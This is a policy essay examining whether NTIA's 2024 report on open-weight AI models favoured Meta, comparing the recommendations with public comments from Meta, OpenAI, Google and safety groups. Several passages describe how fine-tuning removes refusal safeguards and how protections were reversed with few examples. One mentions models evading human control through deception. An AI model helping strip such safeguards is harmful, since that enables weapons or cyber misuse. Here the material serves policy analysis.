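# Did the Biden administration side with Meta? The 2024 NTIA report on open-weight AI models

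## The executive order and the dispute over open weights, October 2023 to February 2024

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) is the US Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. On 30 July 2024 it published a report on open-weight AI models. A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine what it outputs, and an open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. NTIA advised President Joe Biden not to restrict such models for now, but to gather evidence and stay ready to restrict them later. The advice mattered commercially because AI companies differed on whether to release their weights. Meta, the owner of Facebook, had published the weights of its Llama models, while OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, kept the weights of its leading models private and offered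 the models only through its own service.

Some news outlets reported the outcome as a contest. Axios (2024) listed Meta and IBM under "Winners" and Google and OpenAI under "Losers". In the Associated Press story *White House says there's no need to restrict 'open source' AI*, O'Brien (2024) wrote that the White House was "coming out in favor" of open-source AI, and described an industry debate with OpenAI on one side and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on the other.

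Coverage of this kind conflates two claims that need different evidence. The weak claim is that NTIA's advice benefited Meta and other backers of open models. Supporting it requires showing that the government might really have restricted open weights and that Meta would have lost as a result, regardless of what officials thought of Meta. The strong claim is that the administration chose to side with Meta and its allies against closed laboratories and AI safety groups. A benefit to Meta cannot establish this. It would take evidence that the camps asked for different things and that NTIA gave Meta's camp what it wanted where they differed. NTIA's reasons matter too, since an agency can agree with a company on one question because it reads the evidence the same way.

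The strong claim also assumes two distinct camps, but the line between them was less clear than the headlines suggested. Google, one of the "losers", had released open models, as Axios noted in the same item. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *Our position on open-weights models* that the company, a closed laboratory, has "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". Amodei was defending the company two years after the report, so what the laboratories told NTIA in 2024 is better evidence.

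### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

A model turns an input, such as a question, into an output by running it through billions of numbers called weights. During training, which is the expensive part, an algorithm adjusts the weights over a huge number of examples until the outputs fit the developer's goals. The Commerce Department's *NTIA Solicits Comments on Open-Weight AI Models* explained that anyone who has the finished weights can skip this step.

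NTIA's July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), describes how users can fine-tune a model once its weights are published. Fine-tuning means training the model a little further on new data, which takes far less skill, money and computing power than building one from scratch. It can teach a model a neglected language, but it can also remove safeguards, such as the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. People also get round the safeguards of closed models by wording their requests cleverly, but the developer of a closed model can screen what users send and tighten its defences. NTIA found that those measures do not work reliably once the weights are public. Researchers have since looked for ways to make open weights resist harmful fine-tuning, with limited success. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*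 (2025) cites work that reversed such protections with fewer than 100 training examples.

A developer also cannot take back a model after releasing its weights. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7b model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator who could stop the downloads. Even when a developer deletes weights from an ordinary hosting site, people who have downloaded them can pass them on. A government can reverse a mistaken restriction, unlike a mistaken release, although it cannot restore the lost time.

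Supporters of openness start with economics. A leading model is very expensive to train and cheap to copy, and NTIA warned that such markets tend towards a few dominant firms. It compared the more than $7 billion that Meta expected to spend on AI chips in a single year with the $2.6 billion requested over six years for a national AI research resource. Open weights let a start-up or university build on a model it could never have afforded to train. They also let outside researchers look for bias and security flaws without a company's permission, and let a hospital or bank keep confidential records on site by running a model on its own computers. But NTIA thought open weights were unlikely to change competition much among the makers of the most advanced models, because computing power would stay scarce. It also noted that a company can give a model away to entrench itself, which applies to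 Meta as much as to any other company.

Critics see danger in the same features. Nobody monitors a model that runs on private machines, and a person who has removed its safeguards could use it to plan a cyberattack or get help with a biological weapon. Elizabeth Seger, then a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, made this case at NTIA's launch event in December 2023, according to a rough transcript, CDT's *Launch of NTIA’s Public Consultation Process* (2024). She granted that the models of the day added little to what people could already find with a search engine, but she worried about later ones. She also doubted the comparison that supporters of openness often make with open-source software, where many people look for bugs and fix them, because flaws in an AI model may be just as easy to exploit and much harder to patch.

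Much of the dispute is therefore about marginal risk, the risk that open weights add beyond that of closed models and other existing technology. If that risk is low today, a government can wait, provided it notices in time when the risk rises. Noticing in time has become harder. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026).

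At the launch, Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton, made a point that the press mostly ignored: "open source" traditionally means releasing the training code and data as well as the weights, with no limits on use. Kapoor said that the risks of misuse arise as soon as the weights are out, but that many of the scientific benefits depend on the rest. Axios' *Biden team wades into open source AI controversy* (2023) described Meta's releases as coming under "partial open-source terms". A supporter of openness could therefore consistently object that Meta's releases were not open enough.

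### What Biden asked for, and what NTIA could do

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a long set of instructions to federal agencies about AI, on 30 October 2023. Section 4.6 concerned powerful models with "widely available" weights. The official text, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), acknowledges that publishing weights can greatly help innovation, but warns of "substantial security risks", for example that users may strip out a model's safeguards. It told the secretary of commerce, acting through the assistant secretary who runs NTIA, to consult companies, academics, civil society and others about the risks, the benefits and possible ways of managing both, including voluntary, regulatory and international ones. The secretary also had to send the president a report with "policy and regulatory recommendations". The deadline for both tasks was 270 days after the order,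 on 26 July 2024. NTIA appears to have met it, since Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) says the report reached the White House the week before its publication on 30 July.

The order covered only a "dual-use foundation model", and the definition has several parts, all of which a model must meet:

- It has been through training on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw material without labels supplied by people).
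- It contains "at least tens of billions of parameters", a count that roughly corresponds to its number of weights.
- It is applicable across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs very well, or someone could easily modify it to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy or public health.

The order gives three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and evading human control through deception. A model counts even if technical safeguards stop ordinary users from reaching its dangerous abilities. That is the sensible test for open weights, because users can easily remove the safeguards. The size threshold is harder to defend, since NTIA later conceded that size was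 an unreliable guide to capability and that many capable open-weight models had fewer than 10 billion parameters and so fell outside its remit.

Section 4.6 referred the question of open weights to NTIA, an agency with no power to impose an answer, and neither restricted open weights nor ruled out restricting them. *The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA)* (Zhu, 2022), a guide from the Congressional Research Service, distinguishes the agency from the Federal Communications Commission, which Congress authorized to make and enforce rules on communications. NTIA is the president's principal adviser in the field. It also assigns radio frequencies to federal agencies and distributes tens of billions of dollars in broadband grants, but none of its powers extends to the release of AI models. On the day NTIA's report was published, the agency's head, Alan Davidson, told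 Axios (2024) that the information-gathering it described did not amount to "requirements in our report or mandates".

This limits both claims. NTIA could neither impose a restriction on Meta nor lift one. At most, it could make a future restriction less likely, so the benefit in the weak claim depends on how likely one was to begin with. The report was also only advice to the president. It was more than one office's opinion, because the order required consultation with the secretary of state and NTIA speaks for the executive branch on information policy. But the strong claim, that the administration sided with Meta, still needs some sign that the White House adopted the advice.

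### Davidson's speech and Davidson's past

Davidson opened the consultation on 13 December 2023 with a speech at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group in Washington. The prepared text, *Remarks of Assistant Secretary Alan Davidson on Open Artificial Intelligence Models* (Davidson, 2023), presents both sides. For the critics, he quoted a "prominent venture capitalist" who had argued a few weeks earlier that "You don't open source the Manhattan Project". He did not name the speaker. The investor Vinod Khosla made the same comparison in a post quoted in IESE's *The Open-Source AI Debate Pits Tech Leaders Against Each Other*, but Davidson may have been quoting someone else. Davidson said that the remark might be extreme, but that there were "clear concerns" about releasing the most advanced models without restrictions or safeguards.

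Davidson then raised the worry that "only a small set of players" would control access to the most important models, and the harm that closed systems had done to experimentation. He said this did not need to be "an either-or debate" and that policy could promote safety while allowing broad access.

Davidson presented both sides, though not quite evenly. He described the danger of open models as a concern that people had, citing an "extreme" slogan as an example, but presented the drawbacks of closed systems as a lesson that "history has also shown". The review's stated aim was to get the most value from open AI tools while minimising harm, which presupposes that such tools will exist. In an Axios interview published the same day, Davidson said that NTIA was "not trying to prejudge it one way or the other", and mentioned focusing more on present harms such as bias and security than on the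 possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Safety groups that mainly feared future models had some reason to expect that NTIA would not be very receptive. None of this amounts to a preference for Meta. Davidson even deliberately put "open source" in air quotes, because the term meant something different in AI than in software.

Davidson's career fits a general sympathy for openness. The official Commerce Department biography, *Alan Davidson*, lists posts as associate director of CDT, which hosted the speech, and director of the Open Technology Institute at New America, a Washington think tank. Immediately before NTIA, Davidson was vice president for global policy at Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. Someone with that background would know the history of open-source software well and tend to see it as a success. In the July 2024 interview with Axios, Davidson made the comparison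 that Seger had questioned at the launch, saying that opening up software had turned out to make it safer because more people could find the bugs.

But Davidson's career also gives reason to doubt that he was a friend of Meta. He founded Google's policy office in Washington and led the company's government relations in the Americas for seven years, until 2012. If former employers determined the advice, it is odd that it went against Google, which Axios listed as a loser. Nor did NTIA simply defer to industry under Davidson. In March 2024 it called for audits of AI systems, as Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024) reported. Davidson has since become head of government affairs at Databricks, a data and AI software company, but a later job is poor evidence of an earlier motive. At most, his career makes a lean towards openness unsurprising. It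 cannot show that this lean decided the outcome of a report that drew on public comments and consultation across government.

NTIA published its formal request for comment in February 2024 and gave the public 30 days to reply. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Davidson's superior, sounded more anxious in the Commerce Department's announcement, warning that AI "in the wrong hands" could "pose a threat to public safety". The agency asked about the government's role in "guiding, supporting, or restricting" the availability of weights. Restriction was therefore officially under consideration, as the weak claim requires, although its inclusion in a list of questions is little evidence of how likely it was.

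## What companies and campaigners asked NTIA for, February to July 2024

NTIA (2024) issued its request for comment on 26 February, with a deadline of 27 March. The questions ranged from what counts as "open" to whether sites that host models should refuse those that fail safety standards. On 5 April NTIA (2024) announced that it had received 332 written comments, and it gave the same figure in its July report. But the Open Source Initiative counted 362 in *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*. Neither organisation explains the difference. Late or duplicate submissions may account for it. At least one response was late, as NTIA cites one that CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, wrote in May, after the first count.

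Neither total measures the balance of opinion, because a short note from an individual counts the same as a long submission from a company, and allied organisations can file separately. Meta sent a comment, and so did the AI Alliance, a group it had co-founded with IBM (AI Alliance, *Responding to the U.S. NTIA request for comment*). The comments are still the best record of what each organisation was willing to ask for in public, and NTIA said its findings rested "in large part" on them and on its meetings with outside experts.

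### Meta's seven recommendations

Meta filed nearly 50 pages, ending with seven recommendations for the US government:

1. Minimise restrictions on open models, and use such models throughout the federal government.
2. Focus on the responsible development of all AI models, open or closed, and weigh the benefits of openness against its marginal risks.
3. Fund the agencies' work under Biden's order, in particular the US AI Safety Institute, a new body in the Commerce Department for testing advanced models.
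4. Speed up the institute's work and its cooperation with similar institutes abroad.
5. Support bipartisan federal legislation to develop common standards.
6. Make "responsible open source" a central part of foreign and trade policy.
7. Protect American companies abroad from discrimination and from forced transfers of technology.

Much of this had little to do with open weights. OpenAI also supported the safety institute, and a company with closed models would want protection from foreign regulators just as much.

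Meta objected to regulation largely because of its timing. It asked the government not to pursue "hard law at this time" and to align the many voluntary codes first, because researchers had not agreed on how to measure a model's dangers. It thought that any test that Congress or an agency required would soon be out of date, and that rules should mainly address how people use a model. Its fifth recommendation did recommend legislation, but for developing standards, and a federal law could also spare the company a different set of rules in each state.

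NTIA had asked whether computing power was a useful measure of risk. Biden's order used a threshold of 10^26 operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs to train a model. Meta replied that computing power was "not a useful proxy for risk over time", because computing was getting cheaper and someone could fine-tune a smaller model to be just as dangerous. This is a good point, but it does not clearly favour Meta, because a government worried about dangerous small models has reason to look at more models. Google, which wanted more caution about open releases, also told NTIA to consider capability separately from size.

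Meta also conceded that "not necessarily every model should be open sourced", citing two of its own. It had limited access to Audiobox, which generates speech, to a small group of researchers because people might use it to impersonate others, and it had not released a model that reconstructs images from brain activity. Meta said it knew of no technique for regaining control of published weights from a determined and well-resourced actor. It also acknowledged that releasing a model might make no business sense, given estimates that training the next generation would cost more than $1 billion.

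Meta asked that developers remain free to decide how much to release, and it opposed any duty to give outsiders access to training data. At NTIA's launch event, Kapoor had linked scientific benefits to fuller openness than Meta's position would require.

Meta's main argument to a government audience was about national power. It warned that if the United States restricted open models, other countries would fill the gap with models that might not reflect American values. It compared such restrictions to old export controls on encryption in web browsers, which the government later rolled back. But the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported in a passage NTIA quoted that leading Chinese laboratories had used Llama's architecture and training process to build models of similar performance. Open American models may therefore spread American technology while also helping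 a rival catch up.

According to the Open Source Initiative's summary, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told NTIA to be wary of general claims about the risks of open models, "especially those made by AI companies seeking to insulate themselves from market competition". The suspicion is reasonable, since a company that sells access to a model gains if the government stops a rival from giving one away. But Andreessen Horowitz had a financial interest too, having invested in the open-model developer Mistral, and one of its founders, Marc Andreessen, sat on Meta's board.

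### What the closed laboratories asked for

OpenAI (2024) told NTIA that "the best American AI ecosystem will include both" open releases and services like its own, and it did not ask for restrictions on open weights. It noted that it had published the weights of CLIP, which matches images to text, and Whisper, which transcribes speech. It defended keeping its leading models closed by citing its recent work with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using its models. It said this would have been impossible if the hackers had been running the models on their own machines.

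OpenAI asked that developers of models costing "hundreds of millions of dollars or more" assess whether a model could cause a catastrophe and, if the risk was high, reduce it before release, whether or not they planned to publish the weights. It wanted cheaper models exempted because assessments would consume too much of a small developer's budget. This exemption fits poorly with the theory that OpenAI wanted to shut out competition, at least from start-ups and universities. But Meta was one of the few developers of open models with enough money to build the kind the proposal covered.

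The same standard would also be harder for an open model to meet. OpenAI noted that developers of open models may be unable to rely on safeguards, and that testers should test the changes a malicious user might make to the model. A company could release a somewhat dangerous model through its own service, with monitoring and filters, even if it could not safely publish the weights. So Meta and OpenAI could both tell NTIA that open and closed models should face the same rules, and still expect very different results.

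OpenAI may not have wanted these assessments to be compulsory. It wrote that developers "should" carry them out and praised the "voluntary" approach of the US AI Safety Institute. OpenAI and Meta were closer on binding law than the news coverage implied.

Google went further towards restriction, although it had just published the weights of its small Gemma models. In its *Response to Request for Comment* (2024), Google said that the benefits of many open models still outweighed the risks, but that future models with dangerous capabilities might need "a presumption against the open release of their weights". It suggested guidelines under which a developer would first offer its most capable models through a controlled service "for an extended period of time without major safety incidents". Such a delay would have prevented Meta from publishing its best model as soon as it was ready. Google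 raised this as a possible guideline to work out with governments and civil society, and did not propose a ban.

Microsoft (2024), OpenAI's largest backer, mostly wanted voluntary frameworks and attention to marginal risk, much as Meta did. It made an exception for models that could seriously help someone produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, for which it said the government could require a licence or restrict exports. It thought the danger might be great enough to justify these measures however widely the developer distributed the model, so a closed model could need a licence too.

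None of the 31 replies that the Open Source Initiative summarised came from Anthropic, but the selection is too small to show whether the company commented. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group worried about losing control of advanced AI, argued that publishing the weights of sufficiently powerful models would not be appropriate under the safety frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI (MIRI, 2024). If so, the frameworks would limit what the two companies did with their own models, but neither is a request for the government to restrict Meta.

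### Safety groups and the disagreement about future models

The clearest requests for restrictions came from safety groups. The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) asked the government to "prevent the model weights of high-risk AI models from becoming widely available" and to get better at forecasting when such models would arrive. MIRI wanted the government to stop releases that were against the public interest, and thought developers should publish weights only if they could be confident that doing so would cause no significant harm.

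MIRI and Meta agreed that nobody yet had reliable ways of measuring what a model could do. Meta concluded that it was too early to regulate, stressing the harm to innovation and to American influence. MIRI thought it was too early to release powerful models, because a release is irreversible and users may later discover abilities the developer missed. The choice between these positions depends largely on whether regulating too early or releasing too early would be worse. Better tests would narrow the disagreement, which is one reason organisations on every side asked for more work on evaluation.

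Yet even MIRI did not ask NTIA to act against the models of the day. It thought current systems probably could not cause a catastrophe, and it saw a reason to make them more open, since access helped outside researchers study how models work and reduce their risks. This matters for the weak claim, that Meta benefited from NTIA's advice, because if one of the most worried groups was content with the open models of 2024, Meta was at little risk of an immediate ban. Meta had more to lose from a rule for later models, and there Google's idea of a presumption was also a threat.

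Other groups concerned with safety were harder to classify as for or against restrictions. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, wanted the government to set risk categories, including one for "unacceptable" risk, with matching thresholds and safety measures. According to the Open Source Initiative, it was also concerned that overly restrictive policies would concentrate the market and so make AI companies less transparent and accountable. The Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 had called for a pause in training powerful AI, told NTIA that systems described as open "lie across a spectrum of access". The institute took no position on restrictions in that passage, and Google and Intel made much the same point about access.

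In a comment quoted by NTIA, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said that less than a month after the release of Evo, an AI model of DNA, someone had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. The centre warned that a developer's decision to leave out a dangerous ability was therefore "far from final" once the weights were public. With 7 billion parameters, Evo falls below the size threshold in Biden's order. Thorn, a child-protection charity, told NTIA that people were already using open models to make sexual abuse images of children.

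OpenAI asked for testing but not for restrictions specific to open weights, Google published open models but contemplated limits on future ones, and Microsoft supported openness but accepted licences in extreme cases. The comments therefore did not divide into open companies on one side and closed companies allied with safety groups on the other. Commenters did disagree about future models. Databricks wanted open weights allowed "even at the frontier level", meaning among the most capable models, while the Center for AI Policy wanted the government to keep the riskiest weights private. Meta's requests to the government were closer to those of Databricks, although it accepted that a developer might choose to hold a model back.

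### Supporters of openness outside Meta's circle

Many organisations that favoured open weights were neither Meta nor its investors. Stanford and Princeton researchers urged NTIA to judge open models by their marginal risk (Stanford HAI, 2024). For example, a model that gives instructions for an attack adds little danger if the same instructions are easy to find online.

NTIA quotes 17 comments that support the marginal-risk test or something close to it, including comments from Meta, Microsoft and the Johns Hopkins centre. When Meta recommended the test, it cited a paper by some of the Stanford and Princeton researchers. If anyone influenced NTIA's use of marginal risk, it was more likely those researchers than Meta.

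Civil society groups also argued for openness. In *Comments of New America's Open Technology Institute*, Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024) told NTIA to replace vague talk of danger with precise study of marginal risk. Their institute also wanted a healthy supply of open models to offset the power of a few companies with closed systems. CDT (2024) argued that some smaller models carry risks similar to those of large open ones, and that controlling the smaller models' spread would be much harder, if not impossible. CDT and Mozilla also drafted a joint letter in favour of openness, which the Open Source Initiative signed. Mozilla recalled in *NTIA Affirms the Importance of Openness in AI* that its comments had called on governments to promote and fund research.

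Davidson had worked for all three organisations. If his sympathies affected the report, they more plausibly came from these organisations than from Meta, and the organisations did not share all of Meta's interests. Access Now, a digital rights group, likewise asked NTIA to consider how AI was consolidating the power of "Big Tech", a term that normally includes Meta.

EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its own models, said restrictions on open weights were costly and had comparatively little benefit. It argued that open models let users study a system's behaviour and search its training data for signs of danger. MLCommons, which develops tests for AI models and has both open and closed developers in its safety working group, defended the right to publish weights and saw room for both open and closed models.

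Some supporters of open weights had ties to the industry. Microsoft disclosed in its comment that it sponsored both the Open Source Initiative and the Partnership on AI. Meta repeatedly recommended to NTIA the Partnership's guidance on releasing models, and a Meta vice president, Joelle Pineau, was vice-chair of the Partnership's board. The Open Source Initiative's selection of comments also leaves out MIRI and the Center for AI Policy, which makes support for openness look more uniform than it was. Still, an official who wanted to keep weights open in 2024 had plenty of support to draw on besides Meta's comment.

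### Pressure outside the consultation

Supporters of open models had begun lobbying before NTIA asked for comments. In early November 2023, days after Biden signed his order, investors, founders and researchers wrote to warn him that it could harm open-source AI. The signatories included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and people from Andreessen Horowitz. The letter didn't prompt NTIA's review of open weights, because the order already required it. But the letter shows that Meta's side took the danger of restrictions seriously, which gives the weak claim some support.

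Meta and Andreessen Horowitz also filed federal lobbying disclosures. The law requires filers to list the issues they raised and the agencies they contacted, and to estimate their total spending. They do not have to report what they asked for or how much they spent on each issue. A disclosure that named AI and the Commerce Department would show that a company sought access to officials, but not that it influenced them. Better evidence of influence would be a draft that officials changed after meeting with Meta, or a request that only Meta made and NTIA then adopted. The same limits apply to the closed laboratories, which may have made tougher requests in private than in their moderate public comments.

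Officials could also favour open models for reasons unrelated to helping Meta. On 10 July 2024, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, published a post saying that open-weight models could increase innovation and consumer choice. The FTC was then suing Meta over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. A staff post doesn't bind the commissioners or NTIA, and this one can't explain why NTIA reached its own conclusions. But it shows that people in government with no wish to strengthen Meta could see open weights as a way to weaken dominant companies.

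On 23 July, Meta released Llama 3.1, its largest open model so far, and Zuckerberg published an essay arguing for open AI models. He compared them to Linux, the free operating system that came to run much of the internet, and said that Meta did not depend on selling access to its models. NTIA's report reached the White House that same week, so the essay almost certainly came too late to shape what NTIA wrote, though it might have affected how White House officials received the advice.

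## What the report recommended in July 2024, compared with what Meta had asked for

NTIA weighed three policies for open-weight models:

1. Restrict the availability of their weights.
2. Evaluate models continuously and build the capacity to respond to dangers (the monitoring option).
3. Accept or promote openness.

NTIA chose monitoring over a policy of promoting openness. Promoting openness would have been easier for an agency that simply wanted to help Meta, so NTIA's reasons for rejecting it are relevant to the strong claim that the administration took Meta's side.

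### Why NTIA turned down the other two policies

Restrictions could have included a ban on publishing weights, export controls, or a staged release in which a developer widens access as it learns about the risks. NTIA accepted that such measures might keep models trained on biological data away from people who wanted to make weapons, and might slow research in rival countries. But it thought they could also make advanced AI harder for outsiders to examine, hold back safety research, and drive investment and talent abroad. The risks would persist if other countries kept publishing comparable weights. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have held for software. NTIA added that narrow restrictions might have fewer drawbacks than broad ones.

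Under a policy of accepting or promoting openness, the government would have left developers alone or favoured open models, possibly through subsidies or purchasing rules. NTIA thought this policy would burden developers least and might help researchers and small businesses. But it warned that encouraging openness "may well exacerbate many of the risks" it had described. If a model created a new biological or cyber threat, anyone from a foreign state to an amateur could use that model. The policy would also limit the government's ability to understand new risks and find ways to reduce them. These objections suggest that NTIA had not taken Meta's side.

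Monitoring had drawbacks too. NTIA expected it to require significant public investment and to burden companies, especially small ones. Compulsory disclosures could expose trade secrets, and a badly run programme could spend money without reducing the risks much.

NTIA based this choice on its finding that there was not enough evidence to conclude that restrictions "are currently appropriate, nor that restrictions will never be appropriate in the future".

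NTIA did find that open models already added to the risk from closed models and older technology when it came to sexual abuse images of children and intimate images made without consent. It still did not recommend restricting weights, and it pointed out that people make such images with models far below the size threshold in Biden's order, so a rule based on that threshold would not cover those models. It stated that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than information already on the internet, although it called the comparison "unclear" in the same discussion. The case for waiting was therefore strongest for the large models that the order covered.

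### Collecting evidence, evaluating it and acting on it

The first of the monitoring option's three steps was to collect evidence, and it included several measures that a lobbyist for open models would dislike. NTIA wanted the government to encourage audits and disclosures and, where appropriate, to compel them. It also wanted the government to decide which models should be tested before their developers publish the weights, and to make the results public as far as possible. Meta had told the agency that it was "premature to require specific measurements and benchmarks". NTIA did not say whether a bad result would automatically stop a release.

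Officials would also keep a list of risks, including unlikely ones. For each risk they would choose indicators to watch, thresholds that would prompt them to consider intervening, and possible responses. An indicator could be technical, such as a model's ability to operate other software, or social, such as how many people had adopted a system.

The second step was to evaluate the evidence against those thresholds. NTIA wanted better measures than the number of parameters or the computing power used in training, which it considered useful only for deciding which models to examine more closely. It gave the example of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and beat the older Llama 2 70B on a number of tests, although only the older model was large enough for Biden's order to cover.

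Under the third step, the government would consider acting once a model's marginal risks "substantially outweigh" its marginal benefits. NTIA listed some severe measures:

- requiring a licence before release;
- banning a developer from publishing weights, while letting the public use the model through a hosted service;
- banning public access altogether, including through a service;
- requiring sites that host models to keep restricted weights off their platforms.

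NTIA thought export law or a new act of Congress might provide the authority, but it did not examine the legal question in detail. It said such measures would impose "substantial burdens" on open models and should require significant evidence of risk. It often preferred other measures, such as controlling dangerous materials or improving the filters that catch fraudulent emails.

The report's recommendations depended on expertise that the government did not have. NTIA admitted that the United States lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks and respond to them effectively. Much of its advice was about building that capacity, without which waiting to impose restrictions would have been hard to defend.

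### How long the government would have to react

NTIA used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it. If a closed model became able to help a novice design a pathogen, for example, officials would have until an open model could do the same to decide how to respond. After that, it might be impossible to remove the ability from circulation. NTIA therefore wanted audits of closed models as an early warning of what open ones would soon be able to do.

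Commenters disagreed about how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. The Center for AI Policy estimated about a year and a half, and Unlearn.AI, a company that makes AI for clinical trials, estimated six months to a year. Stability AI, a developer of open models, thought the lag was shrinking. It estimated that an open model took about 28 months to approach OpenAI's GPT-2, but Llama 2 took only about eight to rival GPT-3.5.

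Meta told NTIA that nobody could generally estimate how long open models take to match closed ones. Several of the variables it mentioned, such as the skill of the developer using the model, instead affect how quickly someone can put a model to use. Elsewhere in the same comment, Meta predicted that open models would "continue to match, and exceed" the abilities of closed ones. If that was right, the lag would eventually disappear, and so would much of the case for waiting.

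Even eight months is a short time for a government to respond. Biden's order allowed 270 days, almost nine months, just for the consultation and the report. In eight months, officials would have to notice the new ability, judge how dangerous it was, choose a response and perhaps persuade Congress to pass a law. The UK AI Security Institute's 2026 estimate of the gap for cyber capabilities is four to seven months, which leaves even less time.

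This lead time also exists only where closed models are ahead of open ones. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, told NTIA that academic laboratories had developed most biological design tools (AI models that help scientists design proteins or DNA) and had made them open. If one of these tools were the first model to gain a dangerous ability, there might be no closed model in which the danger could have been spotted earlier. NTIA said that closed models should not be the only early indicator, but it did not explain what would replace them in biology.

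### A worked example from the decision table

An appendix to the report shows how officials might turn indicators into a decision. Its example is the risk that AI models let more people make a weapon. Evaluators would ask how much training a person still needs with a model's help, and how easily that person could get the materials. They could start by testing leading open and closed models themselves.

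In one case in NTIA's table, someone with a specialised master's degree could use a model to make the weapon, and specialist suppliers sell the materials without legal restrictions. The table lists two possible responses, restricting certain classes of models or restricting the materials.

If the government restricts the materials and regulates them heavily, the case moves to another row of the table, where the suggested response is to do nothing if a model lets someone with a master's degree make the weapon. But if a later model let a hobbyist with a bachelor's degree make it, the only response left in that row would be to restrict models. Controls on materials are therefore enough only until a model makes up for most of a person's lack of training.

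Meta would presumably prefer controls on materials. It had made a similar argument about fraudulent emails, which it thought companies should fight with stronger log-in security rather than by limiting access to the models that could write them. Still, restricting models in this table covers access to closed models as well as open weights, so closed laboratories could not expect to be exempt. NTIA presented the table to illustrate the method and did not propose these thresholds. An agency using such a table could also decline to recommend any of the responses.

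### Meta's seven requests

The table below sets the seven recommendations that Meta wanted in the report beside what NTIA recommended.

| Request | Recommendation in the July 2024 report | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Minimise restrictions on open models, and use them throughout the federal government | No restrictions for now, but keep the option of licensing or banning releases; no advice that agencies should use open models | Partly met |
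| 2. Focus on the responsible development of all models, and weigh the benefits of openness against its marginal risks | Judge open models by their marginal risks and benefits, and manage the risks of closed models too | Met |
| 3. Fund the work under Biden's order, especially the US AI Safety Institute | Hire experts and build up the government's capacity; no specific request for money for the institute | Partly met |
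| 4. Speed up the institute's work and its cooperation with similar institutes abroad | Work with other countries on compatible standards; no faster timetable and no agreement between institutes | Partly met |
| 5. Support bipartisan legislation to develop common standards | Standardise tests and audits; no call for legislation | Not met |
| 6. Make responsible open source central to foreign and trade policy | Lead international diplomacy on open models, both to share the benefits and to limit misuse | Partly met |
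| 7. Protect American companies abroad from discrimination and forced transfers of technology | Nothing | Not met |

Some of these results are matters of judgement. Someone could call the fifth request partly met, because NTIA did want common standards, or the fourth not met, because NTIA ignored the specific proposal. But under any reasonable scoring, Meta got much less than it asked for. The marginal-risk test was the request NTIA met most clearly, but it was also the least distinctive, since many other commenters, including Microsoft, had recommended it.

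The first request mattered most to Meta's business, and the company got the part it needed immediately. NTIA wrote that its recommendations supported developers who chose to publish weights "at this time". But Meta also wanted developers to keep control of that choice, and NTIA would let the government take it away. Meta also suggested that hosting sites could tell users whether a model met accepted benchmarks, while NTIA considered requiring the sites to exclude restricted weights.

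NTIA accepted only part of Meta's argument about national power. Meta had called American restrictions, combined with continued investment in open models elsewhere, the "most severe risk". NTIA agreed that open American models could spread American technology and strengthen alliances. But it also warned that rival countries could use them for military and intelligence work, and could get around American export controls on advanced chips by downloading leading models they lacked the chips to train.

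### Help for open models and audits for closed ones

In some respects NTIA went beyond leaving open models alone. It said the government "should also support openness in ways that enhance its benefits", and it suggested subsidies for open models and incentives for research into how they could promote human well-being. NTIA rejected a policy of promoting openness but proposed some of the same methods, which gives the strong claim some support.

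It is less clear that the money would have helped Meta. NTIA's main example of a promising subsidy was the proposed national AI research resource, which would give researchers computing power. Meta expected to own 350,000 advanced chips, so it needed computing power far less than a university with a few hundred. Meta might have gained indirectly if researchers used the resource to improve Llama, but so might anyone else who used their work.

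The executive summary was also more enthusiastic about open models than the report's detailed analysis and evidence supported. In the summary, NTIA stated that open models "decentralize AI market control from a few large AI developers". Later in the report, NTIA was much less sure of this and warned that open weights could make the market look more diverse than it was while a few companies still controlled most of the computing power and skilled staff.

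Some of the new burdens would have fallen on closed laboratories. NTIA wanted audits of certain closed models, especially those more capable than the best open ones, and access to some of them for independent researchers. OpenAI and its peers would have had to submit their models to inspection partly so that the government could prepare for releases by Meta and other companies.

There was a sound reason for this, though it looks unfair to the closed laboratories. New dangers are likely to appear first in the most capable models, and in 2024 those were mostly closed. OpenAI itself had asked that developers assess their most expensive models whether or not they planned to publish the weights. The tests before publication would fall on developers of open models, so the plan is unlikely to have been designed to shift burdens from Meta to its rivals.

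### Whether waiting favours openness

The best argument for the strong claim is that the monitoring option favoured companies that wanted to publish weights, whether or not this was intended. Developers can keep publishing while the government gathers evidence, and nobody can recall weights once they are published.

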